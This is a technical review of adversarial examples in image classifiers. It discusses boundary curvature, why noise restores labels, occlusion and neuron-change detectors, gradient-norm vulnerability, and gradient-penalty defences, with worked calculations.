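Studying the logits directly avoids the distortions of softmax. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, plotted the correct logit minus the largest other logit, which is the margin with its sign reversed. This difference keeps its slope where softmax flattens the loss. In their example with ten classes, raising the difference from 5 to 8 lowers the loss only from 0.05 to 0.01.

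Each plot starts at a natural image and shows the lead at points along two directions. The boundary was far away when both directions were random, but the lead fell steeply when one direction came from an attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack could cross the boundary by changing each pixel value by one level out of 255. This was true for three attack objectives, including the one C&W uses.

Yu and colleagues also compared an ordinary ResNet with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10. Both labelled about 90% of natural images correctly. Under attack with a limit of eight levels, accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 44.71% for the adversarially trained one. The natural image lay at the bottom of a narrow valley in the ordinary network's loss, while the valley in the adversarially trained network's loss was wide and flat.

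For 100 MNIST images, the absolute values of the input gradient's entries added up to about 500 in the ordinary network and 50 in the adversarially trained one. If each pixel changes by at most ε, the largest first-order change in the output is ε times this sum. With ε = 0.01, that is 5 for the ordinary network and 0.5 for the adversarially trained one. The corresponding measure of the Hessian differed less, at 1.26 for the ordinary network and 0.53 for the adversarially trained one.

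All of these measurements were taken at or around natural images, so they do not test whether adversarial examples are less stable than natural ones. They do show that steepness and curvature are associated with vulnerability when the plots leave out the softmax.

### How the boundary bends

Researchers can also measure the curvature of the decision boundary, which does not depend on softmax. At any point on a smooth boundary, the principal curvatures describe how sharply it bends along a set of perpendicular directions. They are all zero for a flat boundary and all 1/R for a sphere of radius R.

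Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, calculated these curvatures for CIFAR-10 networks, using 50 correctly labelled test images. They compared points on the decision boundary between a test image and an adversarial example with points on the boundary between two test images. The boundary bent more sharply next to the adversarial examples. Adversarial training flattened it at both kinds of point.

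Every boundary point had positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others. In the networks with ordinary training, the average curvature near natural images tended to be negative. In the convention of Paiton and colleagues, negative curvature means that the boundary bends away from the natural image on either side of the crossing point. The original class then partly surrounds the adversarial region, and this shape would let noise restore the original label more than half of the time.

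A very slight bend would be enough, because noise moves an image along thousands of directions at once. Suppose an adversarial example lies exactly on the boundary, and the boundary has an average curvature of −k in the d − 1 directions along it. If the curvature is spread fairly evenly, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ restores the original label with probability of about

Φ( ½ σ (d − 1) k )

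where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.03, a recovery rate of 90% requires k to be about 0.028. That is the curvature of a sphere with a radius of 36, while the noise has a typical length of only 1.66. A boundary could look almost flat along any one direction and still bend enough to explain the noise results.

This is the best available evidence for a curved boundary, but it comes from different networks. Paiton and colleagues left networks with non-smooth units, such as ReLUs, to future work and did not test whether adding noise to the same adversarial examples restores their labels.

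They also found that adversarial examples are not isolated points. For each of 100 test images, they searched for up to 50 perpendicular directions that lead to a nearby boundary. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between them. This is compatible with the high recovery rates, because an adversarial region can be wide in those 50 dimensions and still be easy to leave through the rest. Random noise in 3,072 dimensions has only about 13% of its length within any given set of 50.

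Attackers who see only labels must estimate the boundary's curvature from repeated queries, which adds error. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) reports that the mean logarithm of the estimated curvature fell from 1.79 to 1.49 as the number of queries for the initial estimate rose from 10 to 40. The spread between individual estimates was about 1.1, much larger than this drop. Curvatures from label-only studies are therefore rough, and estimates from fewer queries tend to be higher.

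### Covering part of the image

A classifier can be sensitive to a large change in one part of an image as well as to noise, which changes every pixel a little. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, moved a small dark square across CIFAR-10 images and recorded a ResNet-18's predictions at each position. In their illustration, the model kept the same label and high confidence for a natural image wherever the square was, but its confidence on the adversarial version fell at many positions.

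They summarised each image by the average entropy of the class probabilities. With n positions of the square, and p_ij the probability of class j at position i, this is

H = (1/n) Σ_i ( −Σ_j p_ij log₂ p_ij )

The entropy is zero if the network is always certain and 3.32 bits if it always gives ten classes equal probability. Li and colleagues compared 1,800 natural images with 200 adversarial examples from each of nine attacks. The adversarial examples had higher entropy overall, but the attacks differed greatly. Four iterative attacks produced entropy distributions close to that of natural images: PGD, APGD, PI-FGSM++ and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps.

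The examples that stood out most came from DeepFool and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps towards it, and JSMA makes large changes to a few pixels. The DeepFool result agrees with Dziedzic and Krishnan's finding that close adversarial examples are the least stable. The results for PGD and its relatives suggest that adversarial examples are much more stable when an attack continues past the boundary.

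Entropy depends on the network's confidence on the uncovered image as well as its sensitivity to the square. If a network divides its probability equally between two classes, the entropy is one bit, even if covering parts of the image doesn't change the output. An adversarial example on the decision boundary would therefore have high entropy simply because the network's confidence is low. A fairer test of sensitivity would subtract the entropy for the uncovered image.

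The same problem affects the detector that Li and colleagues built from this measure. It flags any image whose average entropy exceeds a threshold, by default 0.1 bits. A prediction that gives one class a probability of 98.7% and a second class the rest already has that much entropy. With a 7 × 7 square and a classifier that was 96% accurate on natural images, the detector was right about 96% of the time for JSMA, 90% for DeepFool, 76% for PGD and 62.5% for BIM, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and kept the best result, so a detector with one fixed threshold would do worse.

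When the test was repeated with a ResNet-18 that was only 80.8% accurate on natural images, the detector's average accuracy over ten attacks fell from about 81% to 65%. The weaker classifier was less certain about natural images too, so their entropy overlapped more with that of the adversarial examples. The difference between the two therefore depends partly on how confident the classifier is on natural images.

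Li and colleagues also compare the 76% for PGD with the roughly 47% of PGD examples that adversarially trained networks resisted. These figures measure different tasks, because the detector makes a binary decision without recovering the correct label, while the adversarially trained network has to classify the example correctly among ten classes.

### Changes inside the network

A network's internal response to an image can change even when its final prediction doesn't. In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) measured this change as the neuron cover change rate (NCCR). They recorded the outputs of the network's neurons for an image, added a small random change to the image, and recorded the outputs again. The image's NCCR is the size of the difference between the two sets of outputs. On CIFAR-10, they limited the random change to 8/255 per pixel value.

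Natural images had a higher NCCR in an ordinary network than in two adversarially trained versions of it. When Pu and colleagues compared natural CIFAR-10 images with adversarial examples on one network, the adversarial examples had higher values overall. This agrees with the direction of the earlier results, and NCCR has the advantage of not relying on the network's final confidence. However, the highest value among the natural images exceeded the lowest among the adversarial examples, so a single number for sensitivity cannot cleanly separate the two kinds of image.

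To separate natural from adversarial images better, they trained a small classifier with 1,792 parameters on the changes in individual neurons. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random adversarial example above a random natural image. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table compares the CIFAR-10 results for a classifier trained on FGSM examples with those of the occlusion detector.

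| Attack | Accuracy of the occlusion detector (Li and colleagues) | AUROC of the NCCR classifier (Pu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 90.0% | 0.997 |
| FGSM | 85.5% | 0.997 |
| PGD | 76.0% | 0.991 |
| JSMA | 96.0% | 0.893 |

The two studies used different networks and scores, so only the ranking within each column is informative. JSMA examples were the easiest to detect with the dark square and the hardest to detect with noise. Pu and colleagues attribute their weaker result to a mismatch between JSMA, which changes a few pixels a lot, and noise, which changes every pixel slightly. A square that covers one of those few pixels removes a large part of the attack.

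The high score for PGD does not show that PGD examples are highly sensitive to noise, because a trained classifier can use any regular difference in how the neurons respond, including which neurons change rather than how much they change. The overall size of the change measures sensitivity more directly, and natural images and adversarial examples overlapped on that measure.

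## Why common attacks stop at unstable points

Dziedzic and Krishnan attribute the instability of adversarial examples to the search that produces them. On this view, the usual attacks happen to stop at fragile points, and a different search of the same network could stop at a stable one. Alternatively, the shape of the network's decision boundary might make adversarial examples fragile wherever the search stops. Testing models with flat boundaries can distinguish the two explanations, because any instability in such a model must come from where the attack stops.

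### Where each kind of search ends

Minimum-norm attacks end almost exactly on the decision boundary, while maximum-loss attacks continue past it. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) therefore uses minimal adversarial examples to study the boundary's shape.

Two experiments with PGD suggest that the stopping point matters. Dziedzic and Krishnan tuned PGD to stay close to the original images, and adding noise brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 back to about 85%. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, ran PGD for 20 steps with the usual limit of 8/255 against a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. Noise made the original class more probable, but on average that class never became the most probable. The networks differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it fits the idea that noise undoes an attack only when the attack stops early.

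Roth and colleagues also measured where their PGD examples lay relative to the decision boundary. On the straight line from a natural image to its adversarial example, the label changed on average 43% of the way along, so more than half of the perturbation lay past the boundary. The nearest boundary in any direction, which they found with DeepFool, was at a mean distance of 0.37 from the adversarial examples and 0.27 from the natural images. The ratio of these distances (1.37) is close to the ratio of the two parts of the line (57 to 43, or 1.33), as it would be if the boundary were roughly flat.

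The PGD examples were therefore slightly farther from the boundary than the natural images. Noise still shifted the logits of the PGD examples towards the original class, but shifted the logits of natural images in no particular direction. Nearness to the boundary cannot explain this difference.

### Splitting the response to noise

Roth and colleagues measured how much the gap between two logits changes, on average, when noise η is added to an image. Tramèr and colleagues split this change into two terms. If y is the predicted class and i is another class, then

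s₁ = average over η of [ z_i(x + η) − z_y(x + η) ]

s₂ = z_y(x) − z_i(x)

The term s₂ is the predicted class's lead before noise, and s₁ is the other class's average lead after noise. Their sum is the average lead that the predicted class loses. At an adversarial example, if i is the original class, s₂ is the margin m and s₁ is minus the average margin after noise.

Minimum-norm attacks such as C&W produce a small s₂ and a large s₁, because adding noise to a point near the boundary often changes the network's prediction. PGD produces an unusually large s₂ because it maximises the lead. This table uses invented numbers to illustrate the pattern.

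| Image | s₁ | s₂ | Lead lost (s₁ + s₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | −7 | 8 | 1 |
| Minimum-norm adversarial example | 3 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Maximum-loss adversarial example | −12 | 20 | 8 |

An attacker can also run PGD on the average loss over many noisy copies of the image, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Tramèr and colleagues point out that this lowers s₁ but can still leave s₂ abnormally large.

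If the margin were a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, noise with a mean of zero would leave the average margin unchanged. Then s₁ would equal −s₂, and their sum would be zero both on the boundary and far beyond it. A maximum-loss example with a lead of 20 would still have an average lead of 20 after noise. Neither nearness nor high confidence can therefore make the sum positive without some curvature in the margin. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the second-order approximation is

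s₁ + s₂ ≈ −½σ² · trace(∇²m)

where ∇²m is the input Hessian of the margin. A positive sum means that the margin curves downwards on average around the point. Roth and colleagues found that a standardised version of this sum separated natural CIFAR-10 images well from PGD examples. The margin must therefore curve downwards more around the PGD examples.

The search may also partly cause this. The margin falls in every direction from a peak, so an attack that climbs towards one will tend to find downward curvature. However, PGD may not get to a peak, because it can reach the distance limit while the margin is still rising.

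### How much curvature nearness can produce

Softmax alone could produce the tenfold rise in the Hessian as an image approaches the boundary. In a model with two classes and a flat boundary, the size of the rise depends on the network's confidence in the natural image. This calculation, which is not from the published studies, assumes that the margin is m = wᵀx + b, where w is a fixed weight vector and b is a constant, and that the probability of the adversarial class is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian is then p(1 − p) · ‖w‖².

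The largest eigenvalue is about 0.0025‖w‖² at a natural image whose correct class leads by 6 logits. At the boundary it is 0.25‖w‖², a hundred times as large. If the initial lead is only 4 logits, the eigenvalue starts at about 0.018‖w‖² and rises by a factor of 14. A tenfold rise requires an initial lead of about 3.6 logits.

Dziedzic and Krishnan's tenfold ratio compares averages, which a few uncertain images can dominate. If 90% of natural images have a lead of 8 logits and 10% have a lead of 1, the average eigenvalue is about 0.020‖w‖², and nearly all of it comes from the uncertain 10%. Moving every image to the boundary would raise the average eigenvalue 12.5-fold, but it would raise a typical image's eigenvalue about 750-fold.

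The curvature falls again past the boundary. An adversarial example with a margin of +6 has the same eigenvalue as a natural image whose correct class leads by 6, and a more confident adversarial example has a smaller eigenvalue. If the stopping point alone explained the instability, very confident PGD examples should have smaller eigenvalues than most natural images.

Confidence also determines stability under noise in this model, because the distance to the boundary is proportional to the lead. Tramèr and colleagues describe this link for logistic regression, which is the same model. A natural image and an adversarial example with equal leads would therefore be equally stable.

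### Why a flat boundary cannot explain the recovery rate

If the boundary between the original and adversarial classes is flat, noise restores the original label at most half the time, however many other classes there are. Fawzi and colleagues noted in 2016 that the overall boundary can have sharp corners where the boundaries between different pairs of classes meet, even in a linear classifier. Such a corner can make the adversarial region narrow, and noise may then easily move the input out of it. But the original label returns only if the original logit overtakes the adversarial one, so the same limit applies.

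The formula given earlier for noise at a bent boundary applies only to examples exactly on it. A second-order approximation in terms of the margin extends it to examples farther inside the adversarial class. This calculation is also not from the published studies. It assumes that only two classes compete, that the margin is close to quadratic over the distance the noise covers, and that the curvature is spread over many directions. After Gaussian noise, the margin then has an average of m + ½σ² · trace(∇²m) and a standard deviation of about σ‖∇m‖. The original label returns when the margin falls below zero. With Φ again the cumulative normal distribution, this has probability

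Φ( −(m + ½σ² · trace(∇²m)) / (σ‖∇m‖) )

On the boundary, where m ≈ 0, a return probability of 85% requires

−σ · trace(∇²m) / (2‖∇m‖) ≈ 1.04

The trace must be negative, so the boundary has to bend around the adversarial example. With σ = 0.03, a noise level that Dziedzic and Krishnan used in related CIFAR-10 tests, the trace must be about −69‖∇m‖, which averages only about −0.022‖∇m‖ per direction over 3,072 directions.

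The 85% figure probably understates the bend, because 85% is about 91% of the network's accuracy before the attack. A return probability of 91% would require a value of about 1.33 instead of 1.04.

The formula's accuracy also depends on curvature being spread over many directions. When the curvature is spread equally over 200 directions and the formula gives 85%, noise restores the label almost exactly 85% of the time. If a single direction contained all the curvature, noise would restore the label only about 72% of the time for the same trace, because it would often move the input very little in that direction.

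The table applies the formula to points at different distances past the boundary, using σ = 0.03 in the middle two columns and assuming that the trace is −69‖∇m‖ at every point.

| Distance past the boundary (m / ‖∇m‖) | Return probability, flat boundary | Return probability, bent boundary | Noise σ that restores half the labels, bent boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 85% | Any small amount restores at least half |
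| 0.01 | 37% | 76% | 0.017 |
| 0.03 | 16% | 51% | 0.029 |
| 0.10 | 0.04% | 1% | 0.054 |
| 0.37 | Near 0% | Near 0% | 0.104 |

This may explain why the recovery window closes as an attack goes deeper. The noise needed to restore half the labels grows with the square root of the distance past the boundary. At a distance of 0.10, that noise makes the network mislabel roughly a quarter of natural images. At 0.37, the mean distance for Roth and colleagues' PGD examples, the required noise would make it mislabel many more. The same bend is therefore compatible with both the high recovery rate for close examples and the failure of noise to restore ordinary PGD examples.

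In a ReLU network, the trace in these calculations has to be estimated with finite differences, at a scale similar to the length of the noise. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) describes such measurements as implicitly replacing the piecewise flat boundary with a smooth one. The term s₁ can be measured without finite differences, by adding noise and averaging the logits. Under the same assumption of a roughly normal distribution, the return probability is Φ(s₁ / s), where s is the standard deviation of the margin across the noisy copies.

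### Measurements of the bend

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) measured the curvature of the decision boundary in two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN, at the boundary point closest to each of 1,000 natural images. The boundary was almost flat in most directions. In the remaining directions, the curvature was more often negative than positive, meaning that the boundary tended to bend away from the natural image.

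The curvature of the decision boundary has the opposite sign when viewed from the adversarial example's side. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* uses this reversal in a geometric argument about why a single perturbation can fool a network on many images.

Fawzi and colleagues compared the sign of the average curvature at natural and attacked images. They expected the two groups to have opposite signs, and found the expected sign for 97% of natural images and 96% of attacked ones on LeNet, and for 94% and 93% on NiN. Their table and text differ on which group has which sign, but the signs are opposite in both. The average curvature is also the quantity that matters for noise, because it is proportional to the trace of the margin's Hessian along the boundary, divided by ‖∇m‖.

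This is more direct evidence for the bend than the recovery rate is, although it comes from different networks. The attack was DeepFool, a minimum-norm method. When Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the perturbations by two or five on an ImageNet network, the curvature test became less accurate, as expected if the bend is local.

Roth and colleagues found a similar shape around PGD examples. They averaged the network's probability for the original class over planes containing the attack direction and a random perpendicular direction. The adversarial example lay inside a cone-like region, with the original class on both sides. The image stayed in the cone when moved farther along the attack direction but tended to leave it when moved sideways. The network's internal features also changed at a nearly constant rate along the attack direction, which suggests that most of the bending is sideways.

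An ImageNet experiment supports Paiton and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples are not isolated points. Fawzi and colleagues took 1,000 pairs, each a natural image and an adversarial example with the same predicted label, and for every pair found a continuous path between the two along which the label stayed the same.

### Does the attack choose the bend?

There is evidence both that the bend is a general feature of the network and that attacks tend to find the places where it occurs. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved boundary directions near 100 training images and found that the boundary was also unusually curved in those directions near 1,000 images they had not used. A search that only exploited the details of each image would not produce this shared pattern.

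Adversarial changes also lined up with these directions, so the attacks made heavy use of geometry that already existed. Fawzi and colleagues projected each change onto a space of 200 shared directions. The projection had 64% of the change's full length on LeNet and 60% on NiN, compared with 25% for random noise.

A minimum-norm search can still favour points where the boundary curves away from the image. Paiton and colleagues point out that, at the boundary point closest to an image, the boundary can curve towards the image only if its radius of curvature is greater than the distance between them, because otherwise another boundary point would be closer. Curvature away from the image has no such limit, so the closest point is more likely to be the tip of a bulge in the adversarial region.

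The strict limit is too weak to explain much by itself. In Paiton and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, changes of length 0.1 lowered accuracy from about 95% to 51%. At that distance, the limit only rules out curvatures above 10 towards the image, while the curvature needed for 85% recovery averages about 0.022 in the other direction. The search may still end at bulges more often than this limit requires, because the boundary is more curved near adversarial examples than between pairs of natural images.

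Paiton and colleagues also found that curvature was much larger within subspaces made from adversarial directions than within subspaces made from random ones. Noise spreads across all directions, so the curvature along an attack's path may overstate the average curvature relevant to noise.

### Testing the gradient result

The bend does not explain why the adversarial class had the shortest loss gradient for only 1% of C&W examples. A linear model can test whether nearness to the boundary does. This calculation, again not from the published studies, assumes that each class k has a logit w_kᵀx and that the weight vectors w_k all have length a and are perpendicular to one another. The gradient of the loss for class c then has length

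a · √(1 − 2p_c + Σ_k p_k²)

The sum is the same for every class, so the class with the highest probability always has the shortest gradient. On the boundary between two classes that each have a probability of one half, the gradients for those two classes have length 0.71a and the gradients for the other classes have length 1.22a. Even an example just past the boundary would have its shortest gradient for the adversarial class. The model therefore predicts 100%, but Dziedzic and Krishnan measured 1%.

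Another arrangement of the weights gives the observed order without any bending. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the input gradients of the original, adversarial and third logits. On the boundary, if the third class has negligible probability, it has a shorter loss gradient than the two leading classes when

(g₁ − g₃)ᵀ(g₂ − g₃) < 0

The condition requires that the steepest way to raise the original class relative to the third also lowers the adversarial class relative to the third. This happens if the original and adversarial logits respond strongly in opposite directions while the third hardly changes. In the model with perpendicular weights, the product is positive, so the condition fails.

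Suppose g₁ and g₂ are exactly opposite and of equal length, and g₃ is zero. The third class then has the shortest gradient until the adversarial class reaches 75% probability, after which the adversarial class has the shortest. The 1% result therefore seems to require both an attack that stops at low confidence and two competing logits that respond more strongly than the others. It also fits Dziedzic and Krishnan's finding that the unusual order was more common when the attack changed the image less.

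An untargeted attack may favour classes with these opposing logits. To first order, the nearest wrong class is the one with the smallest |m| / ‖∇m‖, and this ratio tends to be smaller for classes whose logits respond very differently from the original one. In a targeted attack, the class is fixed in advance. This could help explain why targeted attacks gave smaller gradients for the adversarial class, although those attacks may also have ended at higher confidence.

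### How much comes from the stopping point

Whether noise restores an example's label depends more on where the attack stops than on how the boundary bends. In the calculation with σ = 0.03, noise restores the label 85% of the time for an example on a bent boundary, but only 1% of the time for one 0.10 past it. If the boundary is flat, the rate for an example on it falls to 50%. Stopping on the boundary therefore accounts for up to 50 of the 85 percentage points, and the network's geometry accounts for at least the other 35. The bend has little effect on the label if the attack continues well past the boundary.

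Where an attack stops can explain the whole tenfold rise in the loss Hessian. It cannot fully explain the gradient result, which also depends on how the logits respond relative to one another. It also cannot explain why PGD examples far past the boundary lose so much of their lead under noise. That loss requires a curved margin, although a search for maximum loss may tend to find places where the curvature is strong.

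Tramèr and colleagues showed that a different search can avoid both kinds of abnormality. They made PGD match the logits of a natural image from another class while averaging over noise, and found adversarial examples that a noise test could not distinguish from natural images. Standard attacks had produced detectable examples on the same network, so the network's geometry does not make every adversarial example unstable.

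Changing the network while keeping the attack fixed would test the other half of the explanation, that recovery rates exceed 50% because the boundary bends. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the boundary. If the bend is responsible, then when a minimum-norm attack stops on the boundary of an adversarially trained network, noise of the same strength should restore fewer labels, at a rate closer to 50%.

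## How gradient size and curvature around a natural image decide whether an attack succeeds

The gradient and curvature at the natural image where an attack starts largely determine how far the attack must move the image to change its label. Adversarial training makes both smaller. Researchers have also penalised each of them directly during training, which gives some idea of how much protection each reduction provides.

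### How gradient size limits an attack

If the loss is nearly linear around the natural image, a change δ raises it by about gᵀδ, where g is the input gradient at that image. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the largest rise is ε times the ℓ1 norm of g (the sum of its absolute values), which FGSM achieves. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, the largest rise is ε times the ℓ2 norm of g, and the change that achieves it points along g. For a two-pixel image with g = (0.6, −0.8) and ε = 0.1, the ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by 0.14 and the ℓ2 attack by 0.10.

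*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that, to first order, an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

They tested the rule on CIFAR-10 networks that shared one architecture but differed in training method. The average size of the gradient predicted almost exactly how often PGD succeeded, regardless of training method. However, the attack could change each pixel value by only about 1.3 levels out of 255 (0.5% of the full range), while the standard limit is eight levels. A linear approximation works best over short distances, so this result does not show that gradient size alone decides whether a standard attack succeeds.

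### Why larger images can be easier to attack

If a single neuron is connected to all d values of an image, standard initialisation draws its weights at random with variance 1/d, which keeps the output on the same scale however many inputs there are. A typical weight then has size 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attack adds up d contributions of about ε/√d each, so it moves the output by about ε√d.

Goodfellow and colleagues estimated the effect of a perturbation of size ε as εmn, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs n if the average weight m stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that m shrinks as n grows, so the effect grows only with the square root of n. A 224 × 224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so its network would be seven times as vulnerable under the corrected estimate, rather than 49 times.

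The same growth appears for ℓ2 attacks, but only because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues let the permitted ℓ2 distance grow as √d to keep the change per pixel the same. The ℓ2 length of the gradient does not depend on d, so to first order, an attack with a fixed ℓ2 length would be no more effective on a larger image.

The proof of the √d rule covers fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks of any depth, under assumptions that describe a network before training. The weights must have mean zero and a variance of two divided by the number of inputs to the neuron, weights in different layers must be independent, and each ReLU must block half of its inputs regardless of the weights. The proof does not cover networks with residual connections, such as ResNets, and average pooling makes the gradients smaller than the theorem predicts.

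Training breaks these assumptions, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the result experimentally. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained similar networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The average ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, while accuracy on natural images stayed the same. Copying pixels adds no information and makes the classes no harder to separate, so the growth must come from the networks, not the data. Stronger adversarial training reduced and eventually removed this growth, but accuracy began to fall at about that point.

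A theorem about random weights may remain useful after training because training controls the gradient mainly at the training images. During training, the gradients shrank on those images and grew on test images, and the gap widened with √d. Yao and colleagues had found a similar gap in their small CIFAR-10 network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training data, networks tend to return to their initial gradient properties.

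### From large gradients to actual adversarial examples

A large gradient does not prove that an adversarial example exists, because the slope could level off before the attack reaches the boundary. Later theorems rule this out for several kinds of random network. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that for most inputs x, gradient descent finds an adversarial example at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d. The proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) removes this restriction for two-layer networks and shows that one step along the gradient is enough.

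Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers. Their network has one output f, whose sign gives the class. If f were linear, the boundary would be at a distance of |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ from the input x. They show that the gradient changes very little within that distance, even though individual ReLUs switch on and off, so the linear estimate is nearly right. For an input of length √d, |f(x)| is at most a constant and the gradient's norm is at least a constant, so the boundary is only a constant distance away, which is tiny compared with √d.

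For CIFAR-10, ‖x‖/√d is 1.8% of the input's length, and for a 224 × 224 image it is 0.26%. The distance in the theorem is this figure multiplied by a constant that grows quickly with depth. The proof also assumes layers far wider than in any real network. Bartlett and colleagues show that a random network becomes almost constant if its depth grows as a sufficiently large power of the input dimension, which makes adversarial examples unlikely. Vulnerability at a distance of ‖x‖/√d is therefore typical of shallow random networks but does not occur in all random networks.

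Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay this close to linear after training. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies trained networks, but only two-layer networks with data that lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

### Penalising the gradient

If the dual norm of the gradient measures vulnerability, training can add that norm to the loss and reduce both together. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived such penalties from the minimax problem of adversarial training. They replaced the loss with its linear approximation, solved the inner maximisation exactly, and obtained

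min over θ of the average of [ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖_q ]

where ‖·‖_q is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. To first order, training on an equal mixture of natural images and FGSM images has the same effect as adding (ε/2)‖∇ₓL‖₁ to the loss.

For years, penalties on the input gradient protected models much less than adversarial training with PGD did. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, described the experimental evidence as mixed. Part of the difficulty was the extra computation needed to differentiate the gradient again with respect to the weights. They estimated the penalty from finite differences instead, trained ImageNet models in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, and reported robustness competitive with adversarial training.

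The most thorough ImageNet test comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image network that uses smooth units instead of ReLUs, on natural images while penalizing the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The table gives its accuracy on natural images and under AutoAttack.

| Training | Natural images | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
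|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training (three-step PGD) | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robustness of adversarial training at ε = 4/255 and took 63% as much computing time per batch. Its disadvantage grew from 0.4 to 4.5 percentage points as the attack became larger. One would expect this if the penalty controls the slope at the image but not how the slope changes farther out. However, the adversarially trained network was trained on attacks of 4/255, and it might have done better against the smaller attacks if it had been trained on those.

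The type of unit made a large difference to how well the gradient penalty worked. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their units. With ReLUs, the gradient penalty gave an accuracy of 6.8% under AutoAttack and only 16.9% on natural images. With GELUs, which are smooth versions of ReLUs, it gave 30.0% and 60.3%. Adversarial training was far less sensitive to the choice, with an accuracy under attack of 31.6% with ReLUs and 32.6% with GELUs. To lower the penalty, training uses the derivative of the gradient, but in a ReLU network this derivative misses the jumps in the gradient where units switch. This may explain many of the earlier failures.

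Publicly available models show the same link between small gradients and robustness. In the Swin Transformer, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. In the adversarially trained model, the average was 11 for images where ten-step PGD failed and 76 where it succeeded.

Ten-step PGD against an ordinary ResNet-50 failed on only 0.25% of 10,000 images. Their gradient norm averaged 0.03, compared with about 3,000 for the rest. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so the tiny gradients probably stalled PGD without moving the decision boundary farther away. A network can shrink its loss gradient simply by becoming more confident, so a small gradient is evidence of robustness only if attacks that do not depend on the gradient also fail.

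The direction of the gradient may matter too. In robust models, the gradient is largest at the edges of objects, while in ordinary models it tends to be largest in flat areas. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer to concentrate its class gradients on edges, with no penalty on their size, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0% to 35.0%. The training may also have made the gradients smaller, so this result does not prove that direction protects a network independently of size.

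### How curvature brings the boundary closer

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked out what curvature adds. They consider two classes and write ℓ(x) for the loss of the correct class. The label changes when the loss reaches a threshold t, which is ln 2 for the cross-entropy loss. Let c = t − ℓ(x) be the rise that an attack needs, g the input gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian H, and u the matching eigenvector, with length one. If the loss is quadratic around the image and ν is positive, the smallest successful change r* satisfies

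(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1)

In the second-order expansion, a change of length α raises the loss by at most ‖g‖α + ½να². A successful change must raise the loss by at least c, so its length must satisfy ‖g‖α + ½να² ≥ c. The smallest positive α that satisfies this inequality is the lower bound on the length of a successful change.

For the upper bound, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues try a single direction, u. Moving a distance α along u, or along −u if that raises the loss faster, increases the loss by |gᵀu|α + ½να². Setting this increase equal to c and solving for α gives the length of one successful change, so the smallest successful change cannot be longer.

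The next table uses ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1. The lower bound depends only on the curvature, while the upper bound also depends on the cosine of the angle between g and u. The two cosines are the averages mentioned earlier for a CIFAR-10 network, before and after extra training on adversarial examples.

| Curvature ν | Lower bound | Upper bound, cosine 0.43 | Upper bound, cosine 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
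| 0 | 1.0 | 2.33 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
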